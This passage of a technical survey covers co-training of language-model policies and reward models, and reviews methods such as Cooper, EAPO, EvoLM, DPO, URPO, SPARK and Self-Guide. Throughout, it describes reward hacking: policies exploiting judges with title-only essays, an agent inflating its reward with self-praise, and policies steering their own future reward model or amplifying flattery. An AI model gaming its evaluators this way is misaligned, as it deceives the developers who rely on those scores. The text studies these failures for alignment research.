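Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study what happens between a fixed reference and a fully moving one. Their reference is proportional to πₖ^α · π₀^(1−α), so α = 0 keeps the original policy and α = 1 uses the latest one. Applying this mixture to the worked example, with c = 0.25 and a reference that starts at 0, gives the following results:

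| α | Line with an intercept: policy settles at | True utility | Line through the origin: policy settles at | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 2.22 | 0.80 | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.33 | 3.56 |
| 0.9 | 1.67 | 3.89 | 2.86 | 3.27 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Moving the reference has the same effect on the resting point as weakening the penalty. With α = 0.9, the policy settles where it would with a fixed reference and a penalty a tenth as strong, provided the loop settles. This helps if the reward model rewards the right behavior, but it also lets the policy follow a persistent error further.

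Chen and colleagues analyse identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO, so their loop has no separate reward model. A response's average chance of winning a comparison serves as its reward. They prove that if the updates are small enough and the reference is sufficiently anchored to the original policy, the loop settles on a single policy that gives every response some probability. If the reference isn't anchored at all and people's preferences follow a consistent order, the policy eventually gives only the top response.

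Preferences can also form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, where no response is best. Suppose each response beats the next by 70 to 30, and the policy writes all the responses that people compare. Chen and colleagues' formula then predicts endless oscillation at any update strength if the reference moves fully, but only above a strength of about 8.7 if the reference is fixed.

Both oscillation and concentration occurred in simulations based on human ratings of real responses. However, each comparison in the simulations was decided by a single quality, such as helpfulness or correctness, chosen at random. This can create cycles in the preferences that would not exist if people judged every pair by the same standard.

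Cyclic preferences cause a problem in a loop with a reward model, because no set of scores can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Dong and colleagues show that a reward model's error can grow from one round to the next if the responses it represents worst are also the ones it scores highest, because the policy then produces them more often. The total error rose over ten rounds in their test on synthetic data.

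### Whether a policy should have a reason to steer its judge

FPO deliberately gives the policy an incentive to change its own future data, which other researchers consider dangerous. Krueger and colleagues worry about learners that gain in this way, and Armstrong and colleagues' ideal of an unriggable learning process rules out such gains. In Gauthier and colleagues' theory, by contrast, failing to count the policy's effect on that data causes the collapse.

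The incentive is the same in both accounts, but its effect depends on what the future score measures. With perfect labels and a line through the origin, the refitted reward model's average score equals the policy's true utility, so the policy can raise its future score only by giving better responses. Krueger and colleagues' news recommender, however, can also gain by driving users away.

Small changes to the example make the incentive less reliable. Suppose people overrate every response by y points, so that their reports follow 5y − y². A foresighted policy then stops at 2.5 instead of 2. This is much better than ordinary updates, which continue to 5, but the policy is maximising the labellers' error along with the true utility.

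Comparisons can distort the policy's incentive even when people judge perfectly. If the reference response is always 1, the refitted slope is 3 − m and the policy's average score is (3 − m) · m, which is highest at m = 1.5. Keeping the slope high raises the policy's score but gives people a slightly worse response. If developers instead count only the policy's advantage over the reference response, the score is (3 − m) · (m − 1), which is highest at m = 2. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change a reward model's predictions, but it can change the incentive of a policy that affects the next reward model.

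Gauthier and colleagues note that the exact steering term gives a bonus to responses that push the reward model towards overrating them, which is the kind of incentive that concerns Krueger and colleagues. The approximation that uses the true utility avoids this incentive by penalising overrated responses directly. The version of FPO that did better in the experiments is therefore closer to an error penalty than to foresight.

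The version developers could use in practice lacks this protection. It adds a bonus to any response whose score rose in the latest retraining. If labellers have gradually come to favour flattery, each new reward model will score it higher, and the bonus will make the policy flatter people even sooner. Gauthier and colleagues' judge was frozen, so their experiments could not reveal this problem. A test with a judge whose standards drift, or with a planted bias like Hahm and colleagues', would show whether foresight slows or speeds up the growth of a shared error.

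## Training both at the same time, as two models or as one

Some newer methods update the reward model while the policy is still training, rather than between rounds, or use a single model for both jobs. None of the methods below uses human judgments of the policy's new responses, so the accuracy of the reward depends on some other check, such as an answer key. In several of the methods, that check is weak or missing.

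### Correcting the reward model with an answer key

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy and a reward model together on mathematics problems with known answers. The reward model takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and estimates the probability that the response is correct. On VerifyBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions, its accuracy was 89.4%. Five ordinary reward models, which are not given the reference answer, scored between 47% and 53%.

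Each training step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each question.
2. The reward model compares each response with the reference answer and gives it a score between 0 and 1.
3. GRPO turns the scores into training signals by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If half the responses score 0.9 and half score 0.1, the signals are +1 and −1, and the policy becomes more likely to write responses like the first half.
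4. A program called Math-Verify, which follows fixed rules, looks for responses whose final answer matches the reference. The method picks one of these at random.
5. Another language model rewrites the chosen response so that it reaches a wrong answer, and Math-Verify checks that the new answer no longer matches.
6. The reward model trains to score the original response above the altered one, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

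The reference answers and the program form the anchor. In a test by Hong and colleagues, 96% of the responses that Math-Verify accepted were correct (345 of 360). But it accepted only 63% of the correct responses, because it often fails to recognise an answer in an unusual format. *Cooper* therefore uses the program only to choose examples for the reward model, which then scores every response. Of the 738 responses that the program rejected in the test, 204 were correct, so a few of the altered responses may be correct too.

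The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| *Cooper* | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The paper gives averages of 54.9% and 38.9% for the first two Qwen entries, but its scores on the five benchmarks average to the figures shown here.)

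With the frozen reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy began to collapse after about 120 steps, just as its reward jumped almost to the maximum. With *Cooper*, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising, which is strong evidence that updating the reward model prevented reward hacking. However, *Cooper* beat Math-Verify alone by only half a point, which could be a chance difference between training runs. Math-Verify without any reward model gave nearly all of the improvement over the starting model.

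The reward model's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed within half a point of 89.7% throughout training. The frozen version had almost the same accuracy and still failed. The updates probably removed errors that the policy had learned to exploit and that the benchmark didn't cover. This may be because the two responses in each of *Cooper*'s pairs share most of their wording and differ mainly in whether they are correct, so the reward model can't learn to tell them apart by style. Measuring on-policy accuracy during training would test this explanation.

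### Filtering the judge's scores by outcome

Reference answers can also help to train a judge of something other than the final answer. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* describes a method, EAPO, for answering questions about documents of up to 128,000 tokens. The policy first quotes passages as evidence, then reasons from them and gives an answer. It can reach the right answer by luck after quoting the wrong passage, so the reward covers both the evidence and the answer:

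reward = 0.1 · format + 0.3 · evidence + 0.6 · answer

A language model checks whether the answer matches the reference. A separate reward model scores the evidence. It takes the passages quoted in six responses to the same question and rates each response's set from 1 to 5.

Every 20 steps, the reward model trains on its own recent ratings, but only on high ratings for evidence followed by a correct answer and low ratings for evidence followed by a wrong one. This filter can keep some mistaken ratings. If the policy quotes the right passage but reasons its way to a wrong answer, the filter keeps a low rating for the passage and removes a high one. If the policy quotes an irrelevant passage but guesses correctly, the filter keeps a high rating.

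Lucky guesses of this kind seem to be fairly rare. Human annotators compared a policy trained with EAPO to one rewarded only for its answers, using 100 questions that both had answered correctly. The quoted evidence fully supported the answer in 97.3% of cases for the EAPO policy and 92.6% for the other.

EAPO raised the average score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on eight benchmarks from 58.0% to 63.1%, compared with 59.2% for training that rewarded only the answer. When the researchers froze the reward model, the policy stopped improving after about 50 steps on a benchmark of questions that require several facts, whereas it continued to improve when they updated the reward model.

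The reward model also improved. Over 60 steps, enough for three updates, it went from picking the best of six sets of evidence 69% of the time to 74%. The best set was the one that overlapped most with the passages Gemini 2.5 Pro chose when given the correct answer.

This is some of the most direct evidence that improving the judge can help the policy. It is weaker evidence that improving the policy helps the judge, because the judge might have improved just as much by training on filtered responses from the starting policy. The benefit depended on giving the anchor enough weight. When the researchers raised the weight on evidence to 0.5 and lowered the weight on the answer to 0.4, the average fell back to 59.2%.

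### Changing the judge's instructions

A developer can also change the reward without retraining the judge, by changing the criteria it applies. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model both to answer questions and to write a rubric for each question. A frozen 1.7-billion-parameter judge scores the answers against the rubric.

Training alternates between the two tasks every 50 steps. First the model learns to write answers that score well under its rubrics, then it learns to write better rubrics. For the second task, it receives pairs of answers in which one counts as better, and it earns more reward when its rubric leads the judge to score that answer further above the other. In the main version, the policy's current answer counts as better than one from 20 to 100 steps earlier. Like Mutual-Taught, this assumes that newer answers are better, and it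 fails in the same way if the policy has started to hack its reward.

Neither task changes the judge's weights, but the judge applies whatever rubric it receives, so it isn't a fixed standard. For a question about the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the trained model wrote a rubric that gave 80% of the weight to the answer being 144. That answer is correct, and checking for it is easier for a small judge than assessing the response without it. But if the model had calculated 140, its rubric would have rewarded 140. The same model writes the answers, so it could easily make the same mistake in its answer, and the judge would mark that answer as correct.

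EvoLM's policy averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for a policy trained with rubrics from the original Qwen3 model and 66.7% for one trained with rubrics from GPT-4.1. The policy trained with a conventional reward model did worst, at 59.7%, even though that reward model scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2 and the judge using EvoLM's rubrics scored only 46.0%.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the two abilities need to develop together. They trained the rubric writer first, froze it, and then trained the policy. This gave averages of 68.0% and 68.3%, depending on how they constructed the pairs of answers. The main version of EvoLM scored about one point higher, but it also used different pairs, so co-evolution may not explain the whole gap. With the same two kinds of pair as the sequential versions, joint training reached 68.6% each time, an advantage of only 0.6 and 0.3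 points.

More accurate scoring didn't reliably produce better policies either. With a 0.6-billion-parameter judge, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 22.1% and the policy averaged 67.9%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, accuracy rose to 61.6% but the policy's average fell to 66.5%.

In *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025), a second language model rewrites the judge's instructions during training. In the essay-writing experiment, every ten batches, this model reads some of the policy's responses and their scores, looks for ways the policy is exploiting the instructions, and writes a new version. The weights of the judge and the second model never change.

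With fixed instructions written by experts, the policy learned to write only a title instead of an essay. The 72-billion-parameter judge often gave these titles 4 or 5 points out of 5, and all three runs with this set-up failed. Title-only essays also appeared when the instructions were changing, but later versions of the instructions stopped them.

The resulting policy had an Elo rating of 1,244, based on GPT-4o's comparisons, while the policy trained with the expert instructions had 706. A policy trained with basic instructions that never changed had 1,111, so fixed instructions do not always lead to collapse. The method depends on the second model detecting that something is wrong. An essay with no text is easy to detect, but the judge and the second model were both Qwen2.5 models, and a preference they shared would be much harder to detect.

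### When the policy is its own reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. Its derivation starts from the optimal policy for the RLHF objective, which multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and divides by a number Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

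Both responses in a comparison have the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(β · log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − β · log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)))

DPO adjusts the policy to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The quantity β · log(π/π₀) is called the implicit reward. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of y₁ and halves that of y₂. The implicit reward of y₁ is then higher than that of y₂ by 0.1 · log 4, or about 0.14, so the formula predicts that people will choose y₁ over y₂ 53% of the time.

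Any change in the policy changes the implicit reward, so the two move together by definition. This doesn't keep the reward accurate, because the implicit reward only measures which responses training has made more or less likely. If the policy wrongly becomes more likely to flatter users, the implicit reward for flattery rises too, whereas a separate reward model could still give flattery a low score.

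The DPO formula also leaves much of the policy's behaviour undetermined. Suppose the probability of the preferred response falls from 10% to 5%, while that of the rejected one falls from 10% to 0.5%. The preferred response is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the policy fits people's choice better. But 14.5 percentage points of probability have moved to other responses, which people may never have compared.

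*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' formulas to DPO and found that DPO and similar methods over-optimise. Policies got worse as they moved further from the reference policy, often before completing one pass through the training data. Standard DPO uses a fixed set of preferences, so it has the same problem with distribution shift as one-round RLHF.

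Running DPO in rounds does not solve the problem by itself. If the reference is always the latest policy and the loop eventually settles, the policy π equals the reference π₀, so every response has an implicit reward of zero. This is consistent with Dong and colleagues' result about constant rewards. Fresh labels can correct the policy's errors between rounds, but the protection then comes from the labels rather than from running DPO in rounds.

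### One model that writes answers and judges them

When a language model judges responses by writing evaluations, developers can use the same methods to train its evaluations and its answers. *R-PRM* (2025), for example, uses DPO to teach a model to evaluate mathematical reasoning, preferring evaluations whose verdicts match the labels. Because the same methods work for both tasks, developers can train one model to write answers and judge them.

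*Self-Rewarding Language Models*, by Yuan and colleagues, popularised this idea in 2024. The model writes several responses to each prompt, scores them using a fixed set of instructions, and trains on its own preferences with DPO. The improved model then repeats the process. Once the loop is running, no outside signal corrects the model's scores. In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that the model's ability to judge can fall behind its ability to write, so progress levels off. Later researchers tried having the model also judge its own judgements.

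URPO adds outside evidence to this loop. It trains one model on three kinds of data at once:

- For mathematics and coding problems, a program checks the answer.
- For existing preference data, the model scores several responses, and its reward depends on how well its ranking agrees with the labels.
- For open-ended prompts, the model writes eight responses, scores all of them, and uses its scores as the rewards.

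Kendall's τ measures agreement as the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If the model ranks three responses and gets one of the three pairs wrong, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The model trains on checkable problems and preference data for the first 100 steps, so that it learns to judge before its own scores become rewards.

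Lu and colleagues removed different parts of the data to see how this affected the judge. The table gives scores on RewardBench for models based on Qwen2.5 7B.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 57.22 |
| Checkable problems and open-ended prompts | 62.39 |
| Preferences only, as a separate reward model | 83.55 |
| Preferences and open-ended prompts | 84.70 |
| Preferences and checkable problems | 85.15 |

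Without preference data, the model never became a good judge. Training on its own scores and on checkable problems wasn't enough to teach it what people prefer, though it didn't get worse than the untrained model.

The paper's headline result is that URPO's internal judge scores 85.15 on RewardBench, while the separate reward model scores 83.55. The 85.15 comes from a model that trained on no open-ended prompts, and so never used its own scores as rewards. The result shows that training on mathematics and coding can slightly improve a judge, but not that the self-rewarding loop does. The paper gives no RewardBench score for a model trained on the full mixture of data.

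### Whether answering and judging improve each other

*SPARK* allows a cleaner test of whether one ability helps the other. The model answers questions that have known answers, and a fixed rule gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The same model then learns to judge from those answers and rewards. It practises deciding whether an answer is correct, choosing the better of two answers, and fixing a wrong one.

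The researchers describe a feedback loop in which better judgements lead to better updates for the policy. But during training, the policy's reward comes only from the fixed rule, so learning to judge can help the model answer only because both abilities use the same weights. After training, the model can also use its judgement to decide whether to revise an answer.

The experiments included versions that trained only one of the two abilities. The table gives average scores for a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, and for another that reads only text.

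| Training | Image model: answering | Image model: judging | Text model: answering | Text model: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 42.0 | 51.2 | 45.3 |
| Answering only | 55.2 | 50.0 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Judging only | 53.7 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 42.0 |
| Both | 56.5 | 52.7 | 53.2 | 46.0 |
| SPARK | 58.8 | 54.1 | 56.6 | 57.3 |

Training the image model on either answering or judging also improved the other skill. But most of the improvement in judging after training on answers came from one test, the mathematical part of a benchmark for judging images and text, where the model's score rose from 35.5 to 62.1. Its scores on the other three tests rose by less than 4 points each.

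In the text model, training on answering or judging alone barely helped the other skill. Training only on answers slightly lowered the model's judging score, and training only on judging raised its answering score by 0.4 points. Training on both worked better than training on either alone, and the full method worked much better still. The full method also trains the model to judge its own latest answers and to correct its mistakes, but the comparison doesn't show how much each of these two changes contributed.

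The image model's results also show that acting on poor judgements can make answers worse. In a test after training, the researchers let models check and revise their own answers. The untrained model's average fell from 49.1 to 39.9, partly because it often misjudged its answers. The model trained only on answering improved slightly, from 55.2 to 56.6.

A single model trained both to produce answers and to evaluate them can hack the reward until its performance collapses. Wang, Guo and colleagues describe this problem in *A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss*, which studies models that learn to evaluate their own answers about images and text. The collapse can happen when training has several goals and a fixed way of calculating the reward.

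### Agents that reward their own progress

An agent may take dozens of actions before it learns whether it has completed a task. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, fill this gap with the agent's own assessments. In their method, Self-Guide, the agent writes a short comment on its progress before each action. The comment helps it choose what to do next, and it also becomes part of the reward:

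R = R_env + λ · (sum of the scores for the comments)

R_env is usually 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. A positive comment scores 0.1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −0.1.

An agent could exploit this by praising itself. With λ = 1, an agent that fails after 20 steps of positive comments receives 2 points, while one that succeeds in five steps with positive comments receives only 1.5. Wang and colleagues therefore limit when the comments count towards the reward. In their experiments, λ is 0 for the first 40 training steps, rises to 1 by step 50, stays there until step 70, and falls towards 0 by step 80. The delay gives the agent time to learn to write useful comments. Lowering λ later makes the environment's success score, which the agent can't change by writing comments, the main source of reward again.

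The table shows success rates for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and online shopping (WebShop).

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment's reward only | 86.7% | 59.3% | 71.9% |
| With comments to guide actions | 91.4% | 62.6% | 77.3% |
| With comments also used as reward | 96.9% | 65.0% | 78.1% |

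Writing comments before acting alone accounts for more than half of the total improvement. Rewarding the comments added 5.5 points on the household tasks but less than 1 point on shopping. These success rates also don't measure whether the comments became more accurate during training, as they would if the internal reward were improving.

Wang and colleagues offer one reason to train the two together. They report that teaching an agent to write such comments in advance, from offline data, didn't reliably help in later reinforcement learning. The comments seem to work better when the agent learns to write them about its own current behaviour.

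### Tasks without an answer key

When a task has checkable answers, researchers can check both the policy and the reward model against the same outside standard. Open-ended tasks usually lack such a standard, and the evidence that joint training helps on them is much weaker.

EvoLM is meant for tasks without answer keys, but most of its benchmarks have them. The policy scored 1.8 points higher on average with EvoLM's rubrics than with rubrics from the untrained Qwen3 model, and two coding benchmarks account for all of that gain. On the other ten, it did slightly worse overall. The only open-ended benchmark was a version of AlpacaEval, where the policy scored 42.2% with EvoLM's rubrics, 45.9% with the untrained model's and 45.5% with GPT-4.1's. EvoLM's rubrics tend to list specific things a judge can check, which may suit code better than conversation.

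URPO's results are more encouraging. Its policy beat one trained with a separate, frozen reward model on AlpacaEval 2, by about 2.5 points with two Qwen models and by 5 points with a model based on Llama 3.1. However, only URPO's policy also trained directly on the preference data, so the extra data could explain the improvement. A fairer test would be to freeze a copy of URPO's judge after the first 100 steps and use it to reward a policy that trains on the same data. If that policy did as well, a changing judge would not be necessary.

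Another language model usually judges the outputs on open-ended tasks, and its preferences can affect which method appears to win. In a test on summaries of US legislation, Kim and colleagues compared their changing instructions with a fixed set that GPT-4o had helped to write. GPT-4o preferred the summaries from the policy trained with the fixed set, by 1,149 to 1,079 Elo. The other policy's summaries scored better on measures of similarity to human-written ones. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o prefers writing that follows its own criteria, but they haven't tested this.

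*Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* relies least on outside judgement. Several copies of one model propose solutions, criticise them and revise them. A critique earns a reward if it helps another copy improve its solution. The researchers report better results than with self-rewarding methods, and stable training. But with no answer key or external judge, the model has to decide whether a revision is an improvement. If all the copies prefer longer answers, for example, a critique that asks for more detail could earn a reward every time. The answers would then get longer, and more of the critiques would ask for detail.
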